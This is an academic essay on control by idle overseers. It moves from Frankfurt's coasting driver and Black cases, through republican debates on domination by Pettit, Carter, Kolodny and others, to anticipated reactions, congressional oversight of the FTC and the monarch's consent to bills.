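In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt distinguished things people do from things that merely happen to their bodies by whether the person is guiding the movement while it takes place. Many other philosophers thought that an action must have the right mental causes. Frankfurt's main example, which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, is a car coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he may never adjust them. Frankfurt thought the car was still moving under the driver's guidance, because "he was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.

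Frankfurt's "guidance" requires less than Fischer's guidance control, since a person can have it without steering. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci takes the example to show that someone can be in control of a thing without actively controlling it. If being in control required active controlling, he points out, it would be circular to explain action by control, because control would itself be a kind of action.

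Like the driver, Black watches something go the way he wants and is ready to correct it. Yet Frankfurt used the driver to show that standing by can be a way of guiding, and used Black to show that it can make no difference. Di Nucci argues that the two papers are incompatible, though his argument mainly concerns what would happen if Black did step in.

In his version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. If Black took over Jones's brain, Jones would not be guiding his own movements, so by Frankfurt's 1978 account the killing would not be Jones's action. Treating it as his would be like blaming the baton instead of the policeman who swings it. Jones therefore would not have killed Smith if Black had taken over, so Frankfurt has not shown that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith.

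A defender of Frankfurt might say that Black could alter only Jones's decision and leave Jones to carry it out. Di Nucci answers that Jones was going to decide against the killing and would go back to his own plan unless Black kept controlling him. This answer seems too quick, because if Black had changed what Jones wanted, Jones would have no other plan to go back to. He would then be guiding his own movements, though it is doubtful whether the decision would really be his.

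Smith dies whichever side is right. Black controls whether Smith lives, even if he doesn't control whether Jones is the one who kills him.

### Why idle Black seems different from the idle driver

Di Nucci remarks in a footnote that, on the guidance view, Black seems to take part in the killing even if he never steps in, because he can still intervene. Hardly anyone reacts to the story that way. People readily say that the driver controls the car but hesitate to say that Black controls Jones.

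Perhaps this is because Jones has reasons of his own and a car has none. But if a learner is steering the coasting car while the instructor sits beside him with his hands in his lap, it seems natural to say that the learner is controlling it, even though the car still has no reasons. The difference is that someone other than the idle man is now guiding the car. Jones's reasons matter in a similar way, because they make him a rival candidate for controller. But two people can have control of the same thing. If the instructor let the learner drive into a wall, the instructor could hardly say that the car had been out of his control.

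Neither Black nor the driver explains why the event he controls occurs. The car moves because of gravity, just as Jones votes as he does because of what he thinks of Reagan. So although it may seem more important that Black secures which act occurs but not why, this doesn't distinguish him from the driver.

Alfred Mele argues that the driver's mind helps explain the coasting, because he wants and intends to coast. Carter (2023), in *The Coast is Not Clear*, discusses two of Mele's cases. In one, a demon would have paralysed the driver if he had tried to intervene. Mele thinks that coasting is still something the driver does, even though he could not have intervened. In the other, a reckless driver has resolved to keep coasting no matter what. Carter replies that this driver can still brake, and imagines him heading for a cliff until he sees his family in the road and stamps on the pedal.

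Mele may be right that the driver with the demon is coasting intentionally, but the driver has no control over where the car goes. If a child ran into the road, he would hit her. So the mental state that explains an act need not give a person control of what happens, and someone can have that control without being part of the explanation. Black's absence from the explanation is a good reason to call the vote Jones's own act, but not a reason to deny that Black had control over it. Carter's reply also shows that someone can be able to intervene without being disposed to, just as an editor who has stopped reading is still able to read.

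### Shepherd's measure of control

The difference might instead be that the driver is exercising his control, while Black only has some. *The contours of control* (Shepherd 2013) gives a general theory of both having and exercising control. A person's degree of control depends on how often she would succeed in carrying out a given intention across a large and suitably chosen set of possible circumstances. If 11 out of 100 of Bill's darts would hit the bullseye and 46 would land within an inch of it, his success rate is 0.11 for hitting the bullseye and 0.46 for getting that close.

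Someone exercises control only if their behavior matches their plan to some degree, and does so through the process that normally produces their successes. A batter who shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run has matched his plan perfectly, but he did not exercise control, because he could not do it again.

Black has as much control over the vote as anyone could, since he would succeed every time. Whether he exercises it depends on how we describe his plan. If he intends to watch Jones and step in if necessary, he is carrying out that plan in the normal way. But if he intends to make Jones vote for Reagan, he hasn't done so, because Jones voted for Reagan without his intervention. The same is true of the driver, who is carrying out a plan to watch the car and correct it if necessary, but has not made it go straight.

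The theory also has to distinguish Black from someone who is merely lucky. Imagine 100 elections in which Jones leans towards Reagan 70 times and towards Carter 30 times. Black gets a vote for Reagan in all of them. A neighbour who tries to bring about the same result by wishing for it succeeds in 70 of them, but it would be absurd to credit him with much control. If we consider only the 30 elections in which Jones leans towards Carter, Black's success rate is still 1 and the neighbour's falls to 0.

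Shepherd measures "narrow" control by keeping everything outside the person the same, and "wide" control by varying it. Jones's leanings are outside Black. If Jones leans towards Reagan and we hold that fixed, the neighbour does as well as Black, so only a measure of wide control distinguishes them. To find out how much control an idle overseer has, we therefore have to ask how she would fare with agents less inclined to do what she wants.

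Much of the remaining difference between Black and the driver comes from comparing unlike things. A driver controls the speed and direction of a car, and a car does little else. Black controls only which name Jones marks on a ballot. He doesn't control how long Jones thinks about the vote, what Jones admires in Reagan or what Jones does for the rest of the day. Saying that Black controls Jones sounds wrong because it is mostly false, but it sounds much better to say that he controls which candidate gets Jones's vote.

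### What Jones still decides

Jones can have acted on his own even if Black controlled whether Reagan would get his vote, provided that Jones did not vote as he did because of Black. Whether Jones acted on his own depends on what produced his vote, while Black's control depends on what would have happened if Jones had leaned the other way.

Suppose Jones finds out about the device, sees no point in thinking about the candidates, and votes for Reagan to get it over with. The device still does nothing, but it now helps to explain the vote. Frankfurt replaces the principle he rejects with one that covers such cases: a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Jones might therefore have an excuse if he gave up, but not if he knew about the device and voted for Reagan because he had always liked him.

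Fischer describes a more erratic Black, who tosses a coin just before Jones decides. If it lands heads, he will leave Jones alone, and if it lands tails, he will make Jones vote for Romney. It lands heads, and Jones votes for Obama as he would have with no Black there. This Jones has acted on his own as much as the original Jones did. But this Black has made a vote for Obama less secure, so he doesn't control whether Obama gets Jones's vote, even though he had the power to stop Jones from voting for Obama.

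The original Black is also an unusual overseer, because he would accept only one act. If he had settled for keeping Jones from voting for Carter, Jones could have stayed at home or voted for John Anderson, who ran as an independent in 1980. Jones would then have had regulative control over everything except a vote for Carter. Most overseers allow more than one act, as Pettit's editor does by letting the reporter choose among all the stories that meet her standard. If she would accept only one version of a story, the reporter could still write that version on his own, for his own reasons, but he would have no say in what the paper printed.

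## Is an agent unfree when someone could interfere but does not?

Philosophers of free will ask whether Jones is responsible for a vote he could not have avoided, while political philosophers ask whether a person who lives under an unused power is free. Most political philosophers would readily agree that Jones was not free to vote differently, because the device would have stopped him. They disagree about whether someone is free when an overseer could have stopped him but wouldn't have.

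### The kindly master and the indulgent employer

Republicans base their case on the example of a slave whose owner, usually a kind one, leaves him alone. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept that this slave is better off than one with a cruel master. But he can do as he likes only while his master remains well disposed, so he acts by permission. They say the same of wives under nineteenth-century marriage law. Husbands and masters who had mixed feelings about their power still held it.

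Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, meaning that someone else can interfere in his choices more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In his 2026 example, an employer can fire staff for speaking out for or against the government but lets them say what they like at election time. Pettit says they have latitude but not liberty, because they can speak only as long as the employer is willing to let them.

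Republicans traditionally called such a power "arbitrary". Pettit uses the word to mean only that nothing checks the power, not that its holder uses it badly. The employer's power is arbitrary even if every dismissal he has made was fair.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) argues that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere, even if no one does. He starts from two older views. Thomas Hobbes held that an obstacle makes a man unfree only if it blocks what he wants to do. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. For Berlin, a free person has every door open, including the ones he has no wish to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. A slave can't free himself by flattering his master into wanting something different, any more than a prisoner can free himself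 by changing what he wants.

A slave who charms his master isn't exactly like a prisoner who learns to like his cell, because the slave can walk out of the gate while the prisoner is still locked in. Republicans therefore have to explain why the slave's ability to leave isn't freedom. They answer that he would lose it if his master's mood changed.

Republicans want people to be secure in a set of basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and changing jobs, but they don't ask for complete protection from everyone. Pettit thinks people are secure enough in these liberties if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power of interference. Even without a law, social norms and the prospect of ostracism may sometimes restrain the powerful enough.

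### Could the chance of interference explain it?

Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of interference think they can explain what is wrong with the kindly master too. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Ian Carter (2007) starts from a strict definition, on which a person is unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible. A man is unfree to enter his neighbour's garden if it has a three-metre wall that he can't climb. He remains free to enter if the wall is two metres high and he could climb it with a huge effort, or if the gate is open but he faces a credible threat of being killed if he walks through.

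Carter defends the counterintuitive view that a fine for parking somewhere does not remove the freedom to park there. Threats and offers both work by changing which option a person prefers, and an offer of $10,000 not to park will normally keep more drivers away than a $10 fine. Those who say that the fine removes the freedom to park must therefore say the same of the offer, which few people want to do.

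Carter distinguishes the freedom to do a specific thing from a person's freedom overall. A death threat can leave a man free to enter the garden yet reduce his overall freedom, and a kind man's unused power might do the same. In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) explains that overall freedom depends on which *combinations* of acts a person can perform, at once or in sequence. Suppose an employee would lose her job if she criticised the government. She can criticise it on Monday or come to work on Tuesday, but not both, so she has lost a combination even if she never wanted to criticise anyone. Similarly, the man at the gate can enter the garden, but he can't enter it and then go home for dinner.

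An employer who wouldn't fire her leaves that combination open, so it is harder to say what she has lost. Here Carter and Kramer turn to probability. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, quotes Carter as saying that people under another's power are less free because, as a matter of empirical fact, they are always more likely to suffer constraints. Small probabilities add up over many acts. If a slave has a 1% chance of provoking his master each time he does as he likes, and the chances are independent, then over 200 acts the probability of at least one interference is

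1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

He can be fairly confident of performing any one of these acts without interference, but he has only about a 13% chance of performing all 200 without it.

That figure depends heavily on the chances being independent, and a person's kindness probably doesn't vary independently from one act to the next. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the master is secretly cruel and will interfere every time, and a 99% chance that he never will. Each act still carries a 1% risk of interference, but the risk across all 200 acts is also only 1%. A reliably kind master therefore takes away very little freedom on this account, and the kinder he is, the less he takes.

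Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson also appeal to probability, but without counting combinations. They imagine wanting to paint their house white where a city ordinance forbids it. The ordinance seems to reduce their freedom before a constable knocks with handcuffs, but the mere possibility that one might come does not seem enough. They conclude that freedom is "the absence of any probable external impediments to action". This definition, too, counts a slave as free if the master is unlikely enough to interfere.

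Republicans reply that probability leaves out the slave's dependence on his master's will. Lovett and Pettit deny that they neglect probability, since they want the chance of interference to be as low as possible *whatever the powerful person happens to want*. The chance of interference can be written as *w* × *s*, where *w* is the chance that someone will want to interfere and *s* is the chance that he would succeed if he did. A kindly master might have *w* = 0.01 and *s* = 1, while a hostile neighbour whom the police would almost always stop might have *w* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.02. The chance of interference is 1% in both cases, so someone who cares only about that chance must treat the master and the neighbour alike. Republicans, however, care about *s*, which the master's good nature does not lower.

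Most people would agree that living near a neighbour who could interfere but doesn't is nothing like being a slave, though slavery involves so much else that the comparison may be unfair. Two employees make a closer comparison. One has an employer who could fire her for her opinions but almost certainly never will. The other has an employer who would love to fire her, but a tribunal would almost certainly stop him. The first employee isn't obviously less free, and she may well have the nicer job. But her safety depends entirely on her employer's character, and she has nowhere to appeal if it changes.

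Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, points out that the two sides might reach the same verdicts either because domination just is a loss of freedom from interference, or because the two are different but usually occur together. The case of the indulgent employer suggests that they are different, because his power to fire can stay complete while the chance that he will use it falls towards zero.

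### Does the slave's owner really leave him alone?

Goldwater thinks both sides are wrong to accept that a slave could escape interference. He compares the slave with a prisoner, who is restricted by the prison walls for his whole sentence, whether he struggles or not. It would be absurd to say that the walls interfere only when he pushes against them, since he could then free himself by sitting still. It would be just as absurd to say that a law interferes only at the moment of arrest, since everyone would then be free to commit any crime they didn't commit.

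Goldwater considers the objection that an untouched wall is only disposed to interfere, and replies that a disposition is a real property even when nothing triggers it. On this view, a wall is actually impenetrable before anyone runs into it, so what a prisoner can't do depends on what the wall is like now.

A slave faces many such barriers. Suppose he wants to go to school, denounce slavery in public, keep his children from the auction block, or stop being a slave. His master interferes if he forbids any of this, and if he permits all of it, it is hard to see in what sense he still owns the slave. The law may also forbid some of these things whatever the master says. A kind master can't make a slave free to do what the law forbids, just as a Mafia boss can't make anyone free to commit murder by permitting it. Goldwater suspects that people who imagine a slave suffering no interference are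 really imagining one who resembles Berlin's contented prisoner because he wants only what his master will allow.

Carter and Shnayderman make the related point that non-interference theories in general already count interference that would follow *if* the person acted in certain ways. Joel Feinberg had compared a person's liberties to a set of railway lines. On this comparison, a blocked line is closed even to a driver who has gone another way.

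This seems a good reason to stop using the kindly master as the main example, because being owned restricts a slave in so many ways that his master's temper hardly matters. But it doesn't settle the example of the employer. No law forbids his staff to criticise the government, and he wouldn't punish them for it, so it is hard to say what restricts them. Goldwater says that guards who choose to let a prisoner go are like a wall he can get through, and that he is then free. By that reasoning, the staff are free to speak. Goldwater also suggests that being subject to another's will is itself a standing interference. If he applies that to the indulgent employer, he agrees with republicans about the case and disagrees only about what to call it.

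### If the people can restrain the state, who restrains the people?

Republicans want the state to protect citizens from one another's power. But a state strong enough to do that could dominate everyone, so Pettit wants citizens to be ready to resist it, by revolution as a last resort. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that this solution defeats itself, because a people able to resist the state could also turn on any individual citizen.

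No citizen can make a revolution alone, and most of the time nobody is organising one. So if the people have the power to resist a government, they must have it before they coordinate. Simpson then imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, but none of whom could do it alone. If an uncoordinated people has the power to resist a government, these uncoordinated masters have the power to interfere with the slave. Only their goodwill protects him, and republicans say that isn't enough to make him free. By the same reasoning, everybody is unfree, because everybody lives among people who could together overpower them. But if uncoordinated groups have no such powers, the people can't restrain the state, which then dominates everybody.

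Lovett and Pettit answer that only some uncoordinated groups have the power to act together. Their example is a woman who jogs through the same park every evening. Two men who live nearby would each like to attack her and would be willing to do it together, but neither could manage it alone. They can't do it unless each knows the other is willing and some plan, such as a time and place to meet, is obvious to both. Sounding out a neighbour about an assault is risky in a decent society, so they will probably never learn that they are both willing. They might become a danger to her, but for now they have no power over her.

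In another case the group does have the power to interfere. A Black customer walks into a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. All the other customers are white, and each knows that if one of them tells him to leave, the others won't object and will help force him out if he refuses. They dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace.

The people can be similarly ready to resist a government that abuses its powers. Civic groups watch for abuses, people remember past protests, and anyone who protests can expect support. But someone who tried to rouse the country against a randomly chosen citizen could expect condemnation. Pettit compares the people to drivers, who together can avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. Ingham and Lovett (2019) also argue that the dilemma is only apparent.

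Lovett and Pettit's reply works better for a country than for a household, where three masters might easily discover that they all felt the same way. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave might have good reason to fear the masters, but they say he would fear a power the masters may soon acquire, not one they already have. This treats his problem as a matter of probability, a description they wouldn't accept for a slave with one kindly master. Simpson also seems right that the slave's situation depends only on the masters' characters.

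Even in a country, other people's decency is largely what stops a would-be persecutor. Simpson draws the older republican conclusion that citizens can't be free without civic virtue. His opponents could reply that a neighbour's decency is the kind of check they asked for, because it comes from outside each would-be attacker. But there is no such outside check on the neighbours as a group.

### Must the powerful person know about the power?

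In 2026 Pettit generalized the point about knowledge. Someone who does not know they have the means to interfere has what he calls a material power of interfering, but not a power of interference in the full sense, and so does not dominate anyone. A person can, however, be dominated without knowing it. If she finds out years later that someone could have interfered in her basic liberties, she learns that she was less free at the time than she thought.

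Requiring the holder of a power to know about it is plausible for some powers. A woman who doesn't know the combination of a safe can't open it, even though she can turn the dial. The requirement is less plausible for the employer. Suppose he has never read the clause that lets him fire people for their opinions. If he lost his temper and fired someone for an opinion, the dismissal would stand even though he didn't know about the clause. Yet on Pettit's view, he begins to dominate his staff only when he reads it. Kolodny objected that such a power is likely to be discovered. Pettit accepts this but says it shows only that domination is likely to begin.

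The condition creates a problem for republicans, who wanted freedom to depend on something firmer than a powerful person's attitude, but the condition makes it depend partly on what that person happens to know.

### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. He says they worry about "some counterfactual world" in which the master behaves badly, when the problem is in the actual one. Pettit replies that an actual master's ability to interfere is a fact about this world, and that it differs from the mere possibility of someone acquiring such an ability one day.

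Kolodny's alternative is subordination, which means being inferior to another person. Someone can be inferior because another person has power over them, because they have less power than others, or because they get less respect for no good reason. As Pettit reports the view, a difference in power amounts to subordination only if the stronger person uses the power or welcomes having it, or the weaker one submits to it. Submission includes gratitude at being left alone, so Kolodny can still criticise many kindly masters. He also thinks inferiority is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape, so an employee who could quickly find an equally good job would have little to complain about.

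Pettit answers that domination and subordination are different complaints, and that slavery is wrong in so many ways that both sides can use it as their example. He argues that words like "master" and "despot" refer to people with power over others, not mainly to rank, and that such people tend to rank higher *because* of that power.

Pettit also tests the two views on Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald great power over his wife, Nora. He argues that if the trouble is subordination, Torvald could end it without any change in the law, by being entirely well-meaning and perhaps regretting his power. Nora could also end it by refusing to submit, and Pettit dislikes the implication that she might then be to blame if she gave in. This is awkward for Kolodny, but perhaps doesn't refute his view, since he also wants laws that protect wives. Kolodny may also be right that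 defiance gets Nora something worth having, even though by republican standards it wouldn't make her any freer, however long she kept it up.

### Interference on the subject's own terms

A person may hold a power to interfere, and even use it, without dominating anyone. Simpson describes an example Pettit uses, in which a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet, and she promises to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. When he asks for the key so he can drink tonight, she refuses. She has interfered with his choice, but only in the way he arranged, so she is carrying out his will. If she kept the key out of irritation, or because she had decided for herself what was good for him, she would dominate him.

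The example should also specify that he can enforce the arrangement, perhaps by calling a locksmith, because otherwise it isn't safe for him. If the friend could keep the key for a month and he could do nothing about it, only her promise would protect him, and republicans don't consider a merely moral restraint on a master sufficient.

The same point explains how republicans can accept laws, provided that citizens share control of the state as Pettit's account of democracy requires. Pettit's test of whether they do is that someone who finds the state is about to build a prison behind her house should have good reason to think it was just tough luck, and that the decision didn't depend on officials' ill will. An employer could meet a similar standard if he could dismiss staff only on grounds that they had helped to set and that an independent tribunal enforced.

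### Unfree, but not under control

Pettit says that the doorkeeper has "standby control" over how a person chooses, even if he never shuts a door. This is much weaker than the editor's virtual control, because it requires only that the doorkeeper be able to act, not that he have a standard he would act on. The indulgent employer may have no opinion about what his staff should say, in which case he controls whether they may speak but not what they say. If half of them support the government and half oppose it, he didn't cause that split and wouldn't have corrected any other.

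On Pettit's view, one person can dominate others without changing how they behave. Suppose a clerk doesn't know that her employer could fire her for her opinions, and she writes the same letters to the newspaper that she would have written in a secure job. A colleague knows about the power but is brave and writes his letters anyway. Pettit counts both as dominated. The clerk's ignorance doesn't protect her, and the colleague has good reason to be afraid even though he isn't. Conversely, a shy man in a secure job may keep quiet in front of his boss without anyone dominating him. So an overseer can't find out whether people are free by checking whether her power has changed what they do, although in many workplaces it will have led some of them to censor themselves.

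Even an employer who intended to punish critics might fail to control what the brave colleague says, because the colleague could still write a second letter from home after losing his job over the first. The friend with the key, by contrast, decides whether the man can get to his whisky tonight, but by republican standards this does not make him less free.

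## How can an unused power change what an agent does, and how could anyone tell?

An employee may decide not to send a letter to a newspaper because her employer might fire her for it. This is anticipation, adjusting one's conduct in advance so that an overseer has no cause to step in. Her employer may never learn about the letter. His files would contain no dismissals for opinions, but the same would be true if nobody on his staff had ever wanted to write to a newspaper.

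### What Sir Eyre Crowe forgot

The political scientist Carl Friedrich formulated a "rule of anticipated reactions" in the 1930s and later discussed it in *Man and His Government*. One of his examples was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who was asked in private how much public opinion affected foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced the Foreign Office to change course, which implied that the public had very little influence. Friedrich replied that Crowe had forgotten that his colleagues discussed almost every day how the public or Parliament would react to a move. They usually guessed correctly, so they seldom had to reverse a policy.

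According to Friedrich's rule, a person or group that has made someone reverse at least one decision probably influences many other decisions in the same setting. So he would count Venezuela as evidence of wider public influence, whereas Crowe treated it as the full extent of that influence. The rule doesn't help with an overseer who has never reversed anything.

Anticipating an overseer's reaction can also push an agent in a direction the overseer wouldn't want. Before the First World War, Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to say whether the country would fight alongside France and Russia because he believed the Liberal public would force the cabinet to resign if it promised to. Friedrich thought Grey was right about that and called the hesitation a case of the public's influence. But the French statesman Raymond Poincaré and others claimed the hesitation was a major cause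 of the war. If they were right, the public influenced policy without controlling it, since it can hardly have wanted war.

Anticipation requires more of the agent than virtual control does. He must believe the power exists, have some idea of what the overseer wants, and have a reason to avoid being overridden. Jones doesn't know about Black's device, so he can't anticipate it. A slave whose master acts on whims can't tell what the master wants, though he may try to stay out of sight. A reporter whose editor quietly fixes his spelling knows about her power and what she wants, but he has no reason to avoid her corrections. Her power may even make his drafts worse, if he stops checking his spelling because she will fix it.

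An overseer can also avoid stepping in by choosing agents who already agree with her. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation*, a defence of how the US Congress delegates to agencies, notes that an agent who shares the overseer's goals will probably choose something she finds satisfactory. Such an agent needn't know or care that she could override him. He may behave just like an agent who anticipates her reaction, until she changes her mind. The agent who anticipates her reaction will then change his conduct too, while the one who merely agreed with her will carry on as before.

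### A game on a line

A simple game shows how little we can learn from the number of overrides. The agent chooses a number, which stands unless the overseer overrides it. The agent wants 10 and the overseer wants 4, and each loses a point for every unit between the final number and the one they want. An override sets the number to 4, but the overseer loses 2 points for the time and trouble it takes.

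She will therefore tolerate any number up to 2 away from her own. (If overriding would leave her no better off, assume that she doesn't bother.) If the agent chooses 10, she will override him and he will end up with 4. So he chooses 6, the highest number she will let stand, and she does nothing. If an override costs her 5 instead of 2, he can go as high as 9, and she still does nothing. In general, an agent who wants 10 and knows her cost, *c*, will choose

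*x* = min(10, 4 + *c*)

The table adds an overseer for whom overriding has an even higher cost, as well as two other agents. One of these agents wanted 5 all along. The other wrongly believes that overriding would cost its overseer 8.

| Agent wants | Override costs her | He thinks it costs her | He chooses | Does she override? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | No | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 9 | No | 9 |
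| 10 | 7 | 7 | 10 | No | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | No | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 | Yes | 4 |

The overseer never steps in with the first four agents, but her power to do so shifts the first agent's action by four units and the second's by one. It doesn't affect the third because she would never find it worth using against him. It doesn't affect the fourth because he doesn't want anything she would reject, although she would have stopped him if he had gone above 6. She has virtual control over the fourth agent, within a margin of 2, and none over the third.

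The only override in the table happens because the last agent misjudges his overseer, who is the same as the first agent's and has the same cost of overriding. If he had instead thought that an override would cost her only 1, he would have chosen 5, and she would never have learned that he wanted more. A record of overrides therefore includes agents who underestimate their overseer's willingness to override them, but leaves out those who overestimate it.

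An agent can also be overridden without having misjudged anything. Suppose he thinks her cost is either 2 or 5. If he chooses 6, she won't override him, and he ends up 4 away from what he wants. If he chooses 9, he ends up 1 away if her cost is 5, but 6 away if it is 2, because she will override him and restore 4. Choosing 9 is worth the risk if he thinks there is less than a 60% chance that her cost is 2.

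In this game, the overseer is no better off with an agent who anticipates her. If he chooses 6, she loses 2 points because the result is 2 away from what she wants. If he chooses 10, she overrides him and gets the 4 she wants, but loses 2 points for overriding. The agent gains by anticipating her, since 6 is closer than 4 to what he wants, which gives him a reason to avoid an override. If she could only bring him back to 6, he would have nothing to lose by trying 10 first.

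### Fire alarms and the Federal Trade Commission

American political scientists have argued for decades about which row of that table describes Congress and the agencies it created. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz gave one answer in 1984 by distinguishing two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress look for misbehaviour themselves, while in "fire alarm" oversight they wait until the people affected complain. Fire alarms save members the trouble of looking, and a member who answers one can take credit for fixing something that constituents care about. American law helps people raise the alarm by requiring agencies to announce that they are considering a new rule, take comments from anyone interested and explain their decisions in light of the evidence.

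If this works, members of Congress can correct an agency while knowing little about its work, because other people monitor it. But they will correct only what somebody complains about. McCubbins says members don't suffer politically if scattered groups fail to take part, since such groups are unlikely to become an electoral force. An agency that harms a few large companies will therefore hear from Congress sooner than one that harms millions of people slightly. A lack of complaints is as ambiguous as a lack of overrides, since it may mean only that nobody has noticed the harm.

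Weingast and Moran compared senators' preferences with the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) choice of cases. The FTC polices unfair business practices, and many people in the late 1970s considered it out of control. Weingast and Moran measured senators' preferences by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives to legislators. The scores alone predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC issues.

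They then compared the scores of the Senate's consumer subcommittee with the commission's cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under older laws on textile labelling and small-business protection. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983) presented this work as a test between two theories, agency independence and congressional control.

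The result fits the second theory, but it would also fit a third, in which senators and commissioners were both responding to the same public enthusiasm for consumer protection. Congress's power also wasn't entirely idle in those years. Three members of the subcommittee held hearings on topics that the commission later took up, Congress passed new consumer laws, and as late as 1977 it was criticizing the commission for moving too slowly. William Kovacic, an FTC attorney whose study of its antitrust work from 1969 to 1980 appears on the Cato Institute's website, also rejected the claim that the commission had defied Congress. But he found that Congress was using nearly all its tools for most of the 1970s, which sounds more like active control than an unused threat.

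The years after the 1976 election provided a better test, because only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. The subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. A commission that was anticipating the subcommittee's reactions should have changed course too, but it went ahead with proposals such as curbs on television advertising to children. Congress held hostile hearings in 1979. Over the next two years it halted that rulemaking and the most controversial investigations, and gave itself a veto over the commission's rules.

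Weingast and Moran explain that the commission couldn't quickly drop proceedings already under way, and that its new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, may have been stubborn or short-sighted. This account of the clash is plausible, but it makes the earlier harmony between Congress and the commission look more like agreement than anticipation of correction. Pertschuk had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the legislation that the commission enforced, so he hardly needed a threat to make him enforce it. The episode is good evidence that Congress could correct the commission, but weaker evidence that the commission had been adjusting its conduct to avoid correction.

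### Moe's reply

The political scientist Terry Moe criticized this work at length in 1987. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) quotes his complaint that the theory of congressional control offers "little more than an assertion" backed by talk of rewards and sanctions. According to a summary of his article on Wikisum, a collection of graduate students' reading notes, Moe argued that Weingast and the others had shown how Congress *could* control agencies, but not that anyone should expect it to. Members of Congress want to be re-elected, he reasoned, so they have little reason to pursue an agency that has drifted unless voters are paying attention. If Moe is right, the absence of hearings may mean that Congress has other priorities.

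Moe also doubted that Congress's sanctions were strong enough. He argued that cutting an agency's budget is an odd way to punish it for enforcing a law too little, that the president, not Congress, appoints the heads of agencies, and that new legislation is so hard to pass that the threat of it is weak. McCubbins, who takes the opposing side, concedes the last point. He notes that an agency can escape an override by pleasing a single "veto player", anyone whose consent new legislation needs.

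In the line game, suppose the House wants 4, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 9. Overriding the agency costs them nothing, but all three must agree to it. An agency that wants 10 can choose 9, because the president will block any attempt to lower it. Congress can defeat a presidential veto, but only with larger majorities. The agency gets the same result as it would from a single overseer whose cost was 5.

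Moe credited President Nixon with the change at the FTC that Weingast and Moran had traced to the Senate. In Moe's account, the commission had been a source of jobs for politicians' friends until the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published a critical report. Nixon then appointed two chairmen who cleared out the commission and made it active, while Congress mostly went along, though many members resisted. Moe also argued that the statistical results were spurious. Nixon's role is a serious problem for a study that compares cases only with senators' scores, because his appointments could have changed the caseload in the same years.

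Oversight has also increased since political scientists began to call it neglected. MacDonald (2023) reports that it rose substantially from the mid-1970s, and that Joel Aberbach, who counted the days committees spent on hearings that were not about legislation, found it still high in the late 1990s. The number of hearings still doesn't settle the dispute, since Congress might be holding more of them because agencies are ignoring it.

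Ban and Hill therefore measured what happens after a hearing. They studied improper payments, which an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. These came to $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year, and members of both parties want fewer of them. After a committee called an agency's officials to testify about the problem, the agency's rate of improper payments fell by about a tenth of a percentage point on average. By comparison, the Office of Management and Budget had hailed a fall of one percentage point in a year as a success for one programme. The average rate across agencies rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, despite scores of hearings and five new laws.

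These figures count against the view that Congress gets what it wants, but they don't show what its unused power achieves. As Ban and Hill explain, agencies know that Congress could step in even when it isn't holding a hearing, and the study measures only what a hearing adds to the effect of that knowledge. Without the standing threat, the rate might have been 6% or 16%. Some of the errors also come from fraud by applicants or from information that the agency can't get, and officials may be unable to prevent those however much they fear Congress.

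### Queen's consent

The British monarch's rarely used veto has left better evidence of how drafts change in advance. Under a rule of Parliament, ministers must obtain the monarch's consent to bills that affect the Crown's powers or the monarch's private interests. This practice, now called King's consent, dates back to at least 1728 and is separate from royal assent, the formality that turns every bill into law. BBC News' *Queen shown legislation by convention, Buckingham Palace says* reports that Elizabeth II or the Prince of Wales saw more than 1,000 draft laws in this way. The Palace has said that the monarch has never refused consent except on the government's advice, and has described the role as symbolic.

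Thomas Adams's *Consent to Govern* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) discusses government papers the *Guardian* found on a 1973 bill that would have revealed who owned shares in listed companies. The Queen's lawyers told the government that disclosing her holdings would be embarrassing, and ministers added an exception for heads of state and governments that also covered her. Adams concludes that the Palace's statement is literally true but misleading. The Queen had no reason to refuse consent if she had already obtained the concessions she wanted.

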